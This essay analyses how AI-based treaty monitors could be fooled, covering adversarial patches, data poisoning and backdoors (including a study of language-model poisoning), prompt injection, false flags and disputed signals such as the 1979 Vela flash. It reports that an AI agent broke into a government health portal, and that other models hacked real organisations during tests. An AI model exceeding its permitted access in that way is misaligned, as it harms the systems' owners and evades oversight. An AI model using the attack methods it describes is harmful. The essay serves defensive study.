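A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by *weights*, adds up the results and repeats the process through many layers. It converts the final total into a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.97 for "missile launcher". A training program runs the network on thousands of labelled examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. An *object detector* scores many boxes within one picture and reports every box that scores above a threshold.

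Software can score ground tremors in a similar way. In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, Kharita and Denolle (2025) used about 200,000 recordings from the Pacific Northwest to sort signals into earthquakes, explosions, surface events and noise. Their best classifiers used *spectrograms*, pictures of how a signal's energy at each frequency changes over time. An enforcer could use the explosion score as evidence of a bomb test, but the probability of a violation would also depend on the base rate of bomb tests.

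### How small changes add up

Let *s*(*x*) be the score for a picture *x*, and let *d* be the change an attacker makes to it. To create false evidence of a violation, the attacker looks for the change that solves:

maximise *s*(*x* + *d*), with no pixel changing by more than *e*

To hide a real violation, the attacker minimises the score instead. A small enough limit *e* keeps the change invisible to people.

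In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can be enough. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results, and that its score for a picture of an empty field is 1%. If every pixel randomly becomes lighter or darker by 1% of the brightness range, the changes mostly cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all raise the total. It then rises by 10, which takes the score from 1% to 99.5%. Real networks are more complicated, but many small changes can add up in them too.

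This attack requires access to the digital picture, and a signature made by the camera would expose it. Changes to the scene itself are a greater threat to a treaty monitor. One example is an *adversarial patch*, a printed pattern that can be conspicuous. *PADetBench* (2024) describes two conversions that make physical attacks harder, from a computer file to a physical object and from the object back to an image. Attackers do not control the angle, distance or light in the second conversion, so they commonly optimise the pattern over many simulated conditions.

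### Patches that hide cars

Most adversarial experiments on aerial images have tried to hide objects. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked a car detector with full knowledge of how it worked. They put printed patterns on car roofs or printed strips on the ground around a car, then took pictures from a height of 40 metres on a building and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector normally gave the cars scores above 0.9 and reported anything that scored above 0.5. In the examples they show, roof patterns cut two cars' scores to 0.32 and 0.40, and strips cut another's to 0.29.

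Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, digitally inserted similar patterns into pictures and compared them with random patterns. Without any pattern, the detector scored 56% on a standard accuracy measure that penalises both missed cars and false detections.

| Position of the pattern | Accuracy with a random pattern | Accuracy with an optimised pattern |
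|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20% | 6% |
| Three strips around the car | 27% | 7% |
| Two strips beside the car | 40% | 11% |

On the roof, a random pattern accounted for 36 points of the 50-point drop in accuracy, so most of the drop came from covering part of the car. An ordinary tarpaulin might therefore work nearly as well as an optimised pattern, although Woo and Lee attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to the optimised patterns.

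The physical results in Woo and Lee come from the earlier experiment, not a second field test. In the side street, roof patterns reduced the average score to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while strips reduced it to 43% or 75%. In the car park, roof patterns reduced it to between 21% and 75%. A car that normally scored 0.9 would still be above the detector's threshold at 75% of that score.

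These cameras were also much closer than a satellite would be. The roof pattern measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. In a satellite picture with 30-centimetre pixels, it would cover roughly four pixels by three, too few to show a detailed pattern.

### Patches that conjure objects

An innocent state has more to fear from a pattern that makes a detector report something that is not there. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested such patterns on four versions of a widely used detector.

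The patterns worked well in digital tests. One detector, trained on drone pictures of a military vehicle, had an accuracy score of 0.71 out of 1. A random patch left that score unchanged, while the larger optimised patch cut it to 0.02. The detector still found the real vehicles almost as often as before, so nearly all the loss came from false detections.

Hartnett and colleagues then printed patterns, the largest 1.2 metres square, and tested them on a property in the California desert. They fixed some to the roof of a Jeep and laid others along its route, while a drone filmed 22 video sequences, mostly from about 120 metres up. They ran all four detectors on the footage, which tested each pattern against the detector it was designed for and the three others. They found no frame in which a pattern had worked as intended.

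The prints themselves seemed to work, because close-up phone pictures of them did trigger false detections. Hartnett and colleagues suspect the problem was scale. In one digital test, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size removed the effect entirely. A pattern made for satellite pictures with 30-centimetre pixels corresponded to a square 48 metres across on the ground, about 40 times wider than the print. Someone trying to frame a rival would find it very hard to lay out a print that large on the rival's territory without being noticed.

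*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) also found that printing weakened an attack in a ground-level experiment. Once printed, a digitally optimised pattern lowered a detector's average confidence only from 0.96 to 0.88.

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples do not seriously threaten overhead detectors, at least with current methods. That conclusion is too strong for one experiment with a modest budget, in which only one of the patterns had been optimised to work at different sizes. Du and colleagues varied the size and angle of their patterns during optimisation, and their patterns did hide cars. A framer would probably do better with an inflatable missile launcher, which can fool an analyst as well as the software, than with a patch, which a person would see as a large, strange poster.

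### Radar and seismic data

People find radar pictures harder to interpret, so they rely more on software and are less likely to notice an attack. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated metal reflectors on and around a vehicle. Four reflectors fooled a classifier 69.1% of the time when the attacker knew everything about the classifier but not the radar's viewing angle. Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack against this type of radar, which many satellites carry. The attack also aims at evasion, so it would not necessarily make the classifier mistake a permitted vehicle for a forbidden one.

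Few attacks on seismic classifiers have been published. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) points out that researchers have paid comparatively little attention even to how well seismic detectors work with missing channels or extra noise. An attacker would find it hard to shape real ground motion precisely, because the waves reach each station by a different path. But an attacker who could alter the data inside several stations before the stations signed it would not face this obstacle.

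### Poisoned training data

Poisoned training data can lower a model's overall accuracy or plant a *backdoor*, which is harder to detect because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg demonstrated this in 2017 with a road-sign classifier. It recognised ordinary stop signs but classified one as a speed-limit sign when they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it. A backdoor can survive printing and photography better than an adversarial patch, because the attacker can train the model to respond to a simple trigger.

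Treaty monitors are especially exposed to data poisoning because the states they check supply much of their data. To distinguish a country's mine blasts from bomb tests, developers need recordings of its mine blasts, and they may depend on its government to label them. A government planning a secret test could label signals with some unusual feature as harmless. It could also frame a rival by adding the feature to its examples of violations and later making it appear in data from the rival's territory. Framing would be harder because the government would have to influence both the training data and what the rival's sensors recorded.

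Real violations are also rare. North Korea has announced only six nuclear tests, so developers would have to add simulations or recordings of old tests by the few states that tested to the training data. With so few genuine examples, a handful of false ones could strongly influence the model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a large amount of honest training data dilutes the effect of poisoned documents on language models. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

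At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. In *fine-tuning*, a later and shorter stage of training, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. When the team taught models to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

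Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and they do not know whether more complex behaviours would need more poisoned documents. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also did not test classifiers of images or seismic signals, so their figure of 250 documents is not an estimate of how many false examples would corrupt a treaty monitor. But the experiments undermine the assumption that a state supplying a tiny share of the data can do little harm.

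### A neural network for checking warheads

Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have designed a neural network for verifying warheads under a disarmament treaty that limits them. An inspector has to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead without learning how it is built. Existing methods often compare the object with a reference warhead, but the reference could reveal secrets, and the inspector cannot be sure that the reference itself is genuine.

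*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that does not need the reference. A neutron source triggers fission in the object's uranium. The resulting neutrons pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60% of which contain plastic rods in an arrangement the inspector does not know, and 1,024 detectors count them on the other side. The wall scrambles the pattern so it no longer reveals the object's shape. The network then predicts from the counts whether the object contains enough uranium-235 for a chain reaction.

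Lyu and colleagues tested the idea only in computer simulations. Their published example of a real warhead contains 12 kg of weapons-grade uranium. In one fake they cut the uranium-235 content to 49%, and in another they removed 4 kg of the uranium. They say the network can tell real from fake but give no error rates. *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (The Star, May 2025) reported that the project had completed only its first step.

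The network is designed to accept both a warhead and loose uranium of the same mass and enrichment. Lyu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the network does not reveal the warhead's design. But a state with spare uranium could present the loose material for dismantlement and keep the warhead.

Training the network on simulations avoids using data from real warheads, but the simulations start from the inspected state's declaration of its nuclear material. An honest mistake in the declaration could later lead the network to classify the state's genuine warheads as fakes. The inspected state also arranges the rods in the wall, so it controls part of what the network receives. If someone had poisoned the simulations, a particular arrangement of rods could trigger a backdoor that makes the network accept a fake. Lyu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. They do have both sides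 run the simulations, train the network and seal it together, which gives each side a chance to check the data but does not guarantee that it will find a backdoor.

### Planted text

Some monitoring systems would analyze text instead of sensor data. American officials have suggested that AI could flag worrying biological research, which would involve searching scientific papers, purchase records and news reports. Anyone, including a rival government, can publish such material.

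A language model may follow instructions it finds in a document, a weakness known as *prompt injection*. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found hidden instructions in 17 research papers from 14 institutions, telling AI reviewers to assess the papers favourably. Someone could also hide an instruction to report a laboratory's work as suspicious.

In August 2025 Anthropic used 123 cases of planted instructions to test an AI agent that operates a web browser. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November it reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model, which it said was still a meaningful risk. A monitor that reads millions of documents would give an attacker many chances.

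A low attack success rate can also mean that a defence was tested only against weak attacks. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

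A planted report can mislead a model through false claims alone, without containing any instructions. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a rate of only 5% in a separate test of four chatbots later that year. They concluded that chatbots mostly cited the network when there was little reliable coverage of the subject.

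This explanation is reassuring for well-covered news but less so for treaty monitoring. Few journalists write about a remote military site, so a false report might be the only one.

### Defences and what they cost

In *adversarial training*, developers create adversarial examples and train the model to classify them correctly. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues tried this on a standard collection of small photographs. An ordinary classifier was right 95% of the time on unaltered photographs but only 3.5% under attack. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack to 46% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs to 87%. A treaty monitor that resists attacks better could therefore make more mistakes on unaltered images, even if no attack ever comes. By 2024 the best published accuracy under attack on the same collection was about 74%. *PBCAT* (2025) extends adversarial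 training to object detectors and physical attacks.

*Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that changes to a picture below a calculated size cannot alter how software classifies it. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes the majority verdict, which gives the guarantee if the majority is large enough. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter reported in 2019 that their classifier was guaranteed to be right on 49% of test photographs for any change of size 0.5 or less. They measured size by squaring the change to each brightness value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Changing a single value by half the brightness range reaches the 0.5 limit, so a printed patch, which changes thousands of values, would usually exceed it.

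Other methods give guarantees against patches. In 2022, one of them, PatchCleanser, guaranteed correct answers for 62% of test photographs when a patch covered up to 2% of the picture. Neither kind of guarantee helps against an inflatable launcher, because the launcher is a new object in the scene, not a small change to the picture.

Software can also look for patches. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) suggests running a patch detector alongside the object detector. In a physical test in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), two defences effectively removed a printed patch. A third, which had performed well in digital tests, tended to mistake people for patches. An enforcer could reasonably send a picture with a suspected patch to an analyst but should not treat the detection as proof of cheating, since a brightly patterned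 roof might also set off the detector.

Using several differently built models makes an attack harder, but how much harder is uncertain. According to Du and colleagues, patches made for one common type of detector work poorly against another, though attackers can optimise a patch against several detectors at once. In scale-model experiments, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) hid objects from detectors by changing the objects' surroundings, and they report in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* that the attack transferred well between aerial detectors. Adding a radar to an optical camera would probably help more than adding a second optical model, because a printed colour pattern has little effect on radar.

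Keeping the detector secret also helps, but attackers can learn about a model from its outputs. In 2017 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how they worked. They submitted pictures, used the outputs to train a substitute model, and made adversarial examples for the substitute. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of these examples and Google's 89%. The attacks were digital and the task was simple, but a treaty party could similarly build harmless structures on its own land and see which ones led to an accusation.

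### Letting states inspect the model

A state will want to inspect a model that can impose penalties on it. It may suspect that a rival has planted a backdoor, or that the model makes more mistakes on its deserts and mines than on other countries' territory. But any state with a copy of the model can use it to optimise an attack, and the most successful physical attacks have relied on such access. Releasing only the training data would reduce this risk but not remove it, because a state could train a substitute model on the data.

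Inspection might not find a backdoor anyway. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues used digital signatures to design backdoors that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can detect by testing a model's answers. They also showed that, for some simple types of model, even someone with a full copy could not find the backdoor. States would therefore do better to supervise training from the start, as Lyu and colleagues propose for the warhead network, although supervision gives them the knowledge they would need to attack the network.

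A neutral laboratory could hold the model and run a limited number of test pictures for each state. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the model before use, so that states could later confirm that nobody had replaced it. Once a newer model took over, the laboratory could release the old one so that states could recheck past findings. The release would help a wrongly accused state only after the penalty had taken effect, and it would give attackers clues about the new model if the two were similar.

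Alternatively, each side could build its own secret detector, and a finding could require both to report a violation. A rival could not then convict an innocent state with a rigged detector, but a guilty state could block any finding by building a detector that never reported a violation. Adding a neutral detector and taking a majority vote would prevent this. An innocent state would still depend on the neutral detector being accurate and not being fooled by false evidence.

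## False flags and provocation by third parties

A state can frame a rival without deceiving any sensor or software. It can stage a real violation, which the sensors will report correctly, and let the enforcer punish the rival for it.

### Staged attacks from 1931 to 1962

On 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army set off a small bomb beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, now Shenyang, in north-eastern China. The damage was so slight that a train passed the spot soon afterwards. The officers blamed Chinese soldiers, attacked the nearby garrison and went on to occupy Manchuria. Their story was meant partly for their own government in Tokyo, which had not approved an occupation. The Japanese public largely believed it. A League of Nations commission did not accept that the army had acted in self-defence.

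On 31 August 1939, an SS team seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. The team left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a German citizen with Polish sympathies, as evidence of a Polish raid. Hitler had told his generals nine days earlier that he would supply a propaganda reason for the war and that it did not have to be plausible. The story was aimed mainly at Germans. Britain and France did not believe it and declared war on Germany three days later.

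In November 1939, the Soviet Union accused Finland of shelling the border village of Mainila and killing four Soviet soldiers. Finnish border guards had heard the shots and placed the guns on the Soviet side, and Finland's own artillery was too far away to reach the village. Finland offered a joint investigation, but the Soviet Union renounced the two countries' non-aggression treaty and invaded two days later. Most historians now think the Soviet Union staged the incident. Few foreign governments believed the accusation, and the League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December.

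In March 1962 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed ways to create a pretext for invading Cuba, in a memorandum known as Operation Northwoods. They suggested blowing up an American ship at Guantánamo Bay, and staging a terror campaign in Miami and blaming it on Cuba. They also suggested that an unmanned copy of an airliner could send a distress call about Cuban fighters and then explode. The Chiefs noted that radio stations across the hemisphere would report the loss themselves, so the United States would not have to persuade anyone. Civilian leaders rejected the plan, which was meant to sway American and world opinion.

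At Mukden, Gleiwitz and Mainila, the state that staged the incident also carried out the retaliation. It needed a pretext, but it could go ahead even if most other governments didn't believe the pretext. A state trying to exploit an automated enforcer would have to satisfy the enforcer's rules. The airliner plan would have done this by letting independent listeners supply the evidence.

### Forged clues in the Olympic Destroyer attack

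Malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Wi-Fi, website and ticketing of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. Researchers soon found similarities to earlier malware from North Korea, China and Russia. The clearest clue pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, called a *Rich header*, that lists the tools used to build it. The header in part of Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from a Lazarus program.

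Researchers at the security company Kaspersky compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed tools from the late 1990s, but the program relied on a component that those tools did not use. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program to mislead investigators. Kaspersky published this finding on 8 March, 27 days after the attack.

That discredited the strongest evidence against North Korea but did not identify the attacker. Other analysts found a link between the emails used to break into the network and servers that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had used against American election officials in 2016. In October 2020 the United States charged six GRU officers. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites American officials who said the GRU had also used North Korean internet addresses in the attack.

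An enforcer that scored malware by its similarity to known samples would have counted the copied header as strong evidence against North Korea. The analysts did better by checking whether the clues were consistent with each other and then looking for evidence the attackers had not thought to disguise.

### Catalytic war

In a *catalytic war*, a third party deliberately starts a war between two others. For example, if a missile from an unidentified submarine destroyed an American city, Washington might assume that Moscow had fired it. Arthur Burns analysed the idea in *The Rationale of Catalytic War* (1959), Herman Kahn discussed it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), and Donald Kobe developed a formal theory of it in 1962. They were writing when more countries seemed likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

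Israel attempted a smaller provocation of this kind in Egypt in 1954. Its military intelligence service had agents plant firebombs at American and British targets, hoping Egyptians would be blamed and Britain would keep its troops at the Suez Canal. Unlike the officers at Mukden, the planners needed another government to react. Egyptian police uncovered the network after a bomb caught fire in an agent's pocket.

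James Johnson revived the idea in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, arguing that AI gives third parties, including terrorist groups, more ways to set nuclear powers against each other. They could fabricate recordings of leaders, feed false information into warning systems or launch cyberattacks on command networks. Leaders would also have less time to find out what had happened. Johnson relies on plausible scenarios because no third party has started a nuclear war this way.

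Johnson's scenarios mostly depend on deceiving frightened people. Automated enforcement would remove the fear, but the system would not check for a trick unless its designers had anticipated it. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* describes how an adversary or third party could feed an autonomous weapon information that makes it fire first. In his example, Hamas puts a real targeting radar on the roof of a school to attract an Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and attacks radars by itself. The drone would be working as designed if it attacked.

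### When framing a rival pays

Let *p* be the chance that the enforcer punishes the rival, and *G* the provocateur's gain if it does. Staging the violation costs *C*. If *q* is the chance that someone exposes the provocateur and *L* is the loss from exposure, framing the rival pays when:

*p* × *G* > *C* + *q* × *L*

Suppose the provocateur gains 100 if the enforcer punishes its rival, the provocation costs 5, the chance of exposure is 20% and the loss from exposure is 200. The cost plus the expected loss from exposure is then 45, so the provocateur needs more than a 45% chance that the enforcer will punish its rival.

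A provocateur trying to influence a council of governments must guess how the members will vote, and the accused state's allies may block the vote. If the chance of a penalty is 25%, the attempt is not worthwhile. A published rule removes much of the guesswork because it lists the evidence that will trigger a penalty. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), an article on deceiving military AI, warns that a machine that reliably applies a rule has behaviour that "can be mapped and probed". If a provocateur could raise its chance of success to 70%, the expected gain would be 70 and framing the state would be worthwhile.

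Automation does not always raise *p*. A government may want a pretext to punish a state it dislikes, but an automated enforcer has no such motive. If the treaty requires strong evidence of who ordered an act, a false flag may be less likely to succeed than it would be if an angry council made the decision.

Publishing the penalty also lets the provocateur estimate *G*. A steel exporter, for example, could work out how much extra steel it would sell if a tariff hit its main competitor. But a treaty that caps the tariff also caps the gain, which would be much smaller than the gain from drawing two rivals into a war.

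The cost, *C*, falls because the provocateur has to produce only the evidence that counts under the rule. *C* still depends heavily on which violation is being staged. Staging a nuclear test requires a nuclear bomb, while staging a cyberattack may require a few skilled people or an AI agent.

An automatic penalty also lets the provocateur gain before the plot is exposed. A long council debate gives investigators time to uncover the plot before anyone imposes a penalty, so the provocateur may suffer the loss without getting the gain. A treaty can deter framing by penalizing it heavily, which increases *L*, or by funding better investigations, which increases *q*. In the example, doubling the chance of exposure to 40% raises the right-hand side to 85, enough to deter the provocateur even when it has a 70% chance of success.

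However, a penalty for framing creates another problem, because a guilty state can claim that somebody framed it and may even plant clues to support the claim. The enforcer would then have to decide which of two states had staged the evidence.

### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Baliga and colleagues used game theory to study how uncertainty about the culprit affects several potential attackers at once. In their model, at most one attacker gets a chance to attack in each round. The defender then receives a signal, such as malware that looks North Korean, and decides whom to punish. The defender can mistake a harmless event for an attack, miss a real attack or blame the wrong attacker.

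If harmless events never produce a certain signal, the probability that a suspect is guilty after that signal is:

(*a* × *m*) ÷ (the sum of *a* × *m* for all suspects)

Here *a* is how often a suspect attacks when it gets the opportunity, and *m* is how often its attacks produce that signal. The defender retaliates if this probability is high enough to justify the risk of punishing an innocent state. Each suspect attacks if its gain outweighs the extra risk of punishment that attacking brings.

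Under the formula, if North Korea attacks more often, the defender has more reason to blame it for any attack and less reason to blame Russia. Attacking is then less risky for Russia, so it also attacks more often. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender that concentrates on one or two enemies makes it safer for others to attack.

Their model also shows how detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence. In a hypothetical example, Iran defends against possible attacks by Israel and Saudi Arabia. In each round, Israel, Saudi Arabia or neither can attack, with equal probability. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks. It then learns to detect all of them, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks.

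| Actual attack | Iran misses it | It looks Israeli | It looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Israeli, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. An attack that looks Israeli has a 76% chance of being Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

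After the improvement, only 38% of the attacks that look Saudi would be Saudi if both states behaved as before. Iran therefore stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran's confidence that Israel is behind them falls from 76% to 62%. Iran then stops retaliating against Israel, which also begins to attack at every opportunity. The chance of an attack in any round rises from 43% to 67%.

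An automated enforcer could prevent this collapse by committing in advance to punish whichever state an attack appeared to come from. Israel and Saudi Arabia would then attack no more often than before the improvement. But Israel would have carried out 62% of the attacks for which the enforcer punished Saudi Arabia.

Seeking greater certainty can also make attacks more likely. In another example, the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. Finding the code identifies North Korea with certainty, but its absence makes the other evidence look weaker than before. The United States therefore becomes less willing to act on that other evidence, and the probability of a North Korean attack rises from 25% to 33%.

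In the model, it always helps to reduce false alarms or to detect more attacks without making their source harder to identify. It also always helps to miss an attack instead of blaming the wrong state for it. For a treaty, this means that adding sensors that detect more violations but provide no evidence about the culprit could do harm.

In the model, attackers are also most likely to imitate states that attack often and states whose attacks are easy to detect, identify or copy. Imitating a state whose attacks are easy to identify can work because the defender has good reason to trust a signal that points to that state. In treaty enforcement, a state with past violations and a well-understood weapons programme could be an attractive target for framing.

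The imitators in the model want only to avoid punishment. A state that also gains when its rival is punished has a stronger reason to imitate that rival, so the model probably understates the danger for treaties.

A model by Baliga and colleagues offers an argument for automation, because a defender that can commit in advance to a retaliation policy suffers fewer attacks than one that decides afterwards. But the best policy may involve less retaliation after some ambiguous attacks. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not. An automated enforcer could follow that policy if its rules required strong evidence of who was responsible as well as evidence of a violation.

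### Intrusions that no state ordered

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, it discovered intrusions into its military computers that came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators initially blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, as Baliga and colleagues recount, and nobody had tried to frame Iraq.

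AI agents can now carry out intrusions that no person intended. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

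Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The Australian government did not detect it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but did not notify Services Australia until 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI sent the notice to a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. The government made the incident public later that month.

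If an automated enforcer of a treaty against hacking had detected the intrusion in June and traced it to OpenAI, it would have identified the right company but had no evidence that the US government was responsible. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is generally responsible for private conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. The US government could have denied ordering the intrusion, but OpenAI did not yet know what had happened and would have needed at least until August to find the records that supported the denial.

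OpenAI's records would be the best evidence of what it had asked the agent to do, but OpenAI is a company in the accused country. A government that had ordered an intrusion could blame a malfunctioning agent and forge records to support the story. A third state could also run a similar agent on American computers to frame the United States.

Private and state conduct are harder to distinguish when a government runs the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had found their models hacking real organisations during safety tests. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had gone beyond their intended limits in outside tests with internet access, including tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. If the institute's tests had disrupted a foreign network, the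 affected state could have correctly traced the activity to a British government body even though no official had intended the disruption.

Faster reporting would help innocent states explain such incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notifying victims was at their discretion. In November the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to make reporting compulsory. A treaty could require the same of companies in every member state, but a company can report only what it has noticed. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that 84 days passed between the Medicare intrusion and OpenAI's notice.

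### Are false flags too rare to matter?

Known false flags are uncommon, and all those described here eventually came to light. There is no clear case of a third party starting a war between two major powers. False flags are less of a concern for some treaties. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so few could stage a nuclear test, and the debris might help investigators identify the bomb's maker.

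False flags and plans for them can stay hidden for years. The League's commission published its report on Manchuria more than a year after the Mukden bomb. By then Japan had set up a puppet state there, which lasted until 1945. Detailed accounts by the plotters appeared only after the war. The Northwoods memorandum stayed secret for 35 years. Unexposed false flags would still be recorded as genuine attacks, so nobody knows how rare false flags are.

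Even rare false flags can mislead an enforcer if real violations are rarer or only slightly more common. Suppose a treaty deters its members so well that they commit only one violation between them every 50 years, and someone stages a violation once a century. One in three apparent violations would then be staged.

Waiting before imposing a penalty would prevent some of these mistakes. A three-month delay would have given Kaspersky time to find the forged header in Olympic Destroyer and OpenAI time to report the Medicare intrusion, but the League's commission took longer than that to report on Mukden.

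## Ambiguous signals and how they were judged

Governments have sometimes taken years to decide what a suspicious signal meant, and sometimes they have never agreed. They argued over five such signals between 1979 and 2026. Each time the instruments had recorded something real, but they disagreed about what it was.

### A double flash over the ocean, 1979

At 00:53 GMT on 22 September 1979, two light sensors on the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice because its shock wave heats the surrounding air until the air glows and blocks the light from inside. The light fades, then returns as the shock wave cools and becomes transparent. The recorded double flash fitted an explosion of two to three kilotons, which a 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere would have prohibited.

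The satellites' earlier detections were a weak guide to whether the 1979 flash, which no government had claimed, was nuclear. All 41 of their earlier double flashes had come from nuclear explosions, according to a Wikipedia passage quoted in Intel Today's *On This Day* (2020). Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for predicting from an unbroken run, would give the next flash about a 98% chance of being nuclear too. But the earlier flashes came from known testing programmes, and by 1979 only China still tested in the atmosphere.

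By October, American intelligence agencies were highly confident that the flash was nuclear, although nobody had found radioactive debris. The White House then asked a panel of outside scientists, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology engineer Jack Ruina, to examine the data. The panel noticed that the satellite's two sensors had recorded different strengths for the second flash. Both should record a distant explosion similarly, but a small object nearby could appear brighter to one of them. In mid-1980 the panel concluded that the flash was more probably sunlight reflected by debris from a tiny meteoroid hitting the satellite (Wright and De Geer, 2017, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*).

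Many officials and government scientists disagreed with the White House study, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2006). A panel sponsored by the CIA had already judged a nuclear test likely. A senior intelligence official called the study a "whitewash" influenced by "political considerations", the National Security Archive (2016) reports. The main suspect was Israel, perhaps with South African help, and a finding against it would have been awkward for Washington. Cohen and Burr, reporting on a 2019 conference of former officials, write that American agencies never reached a consensus.

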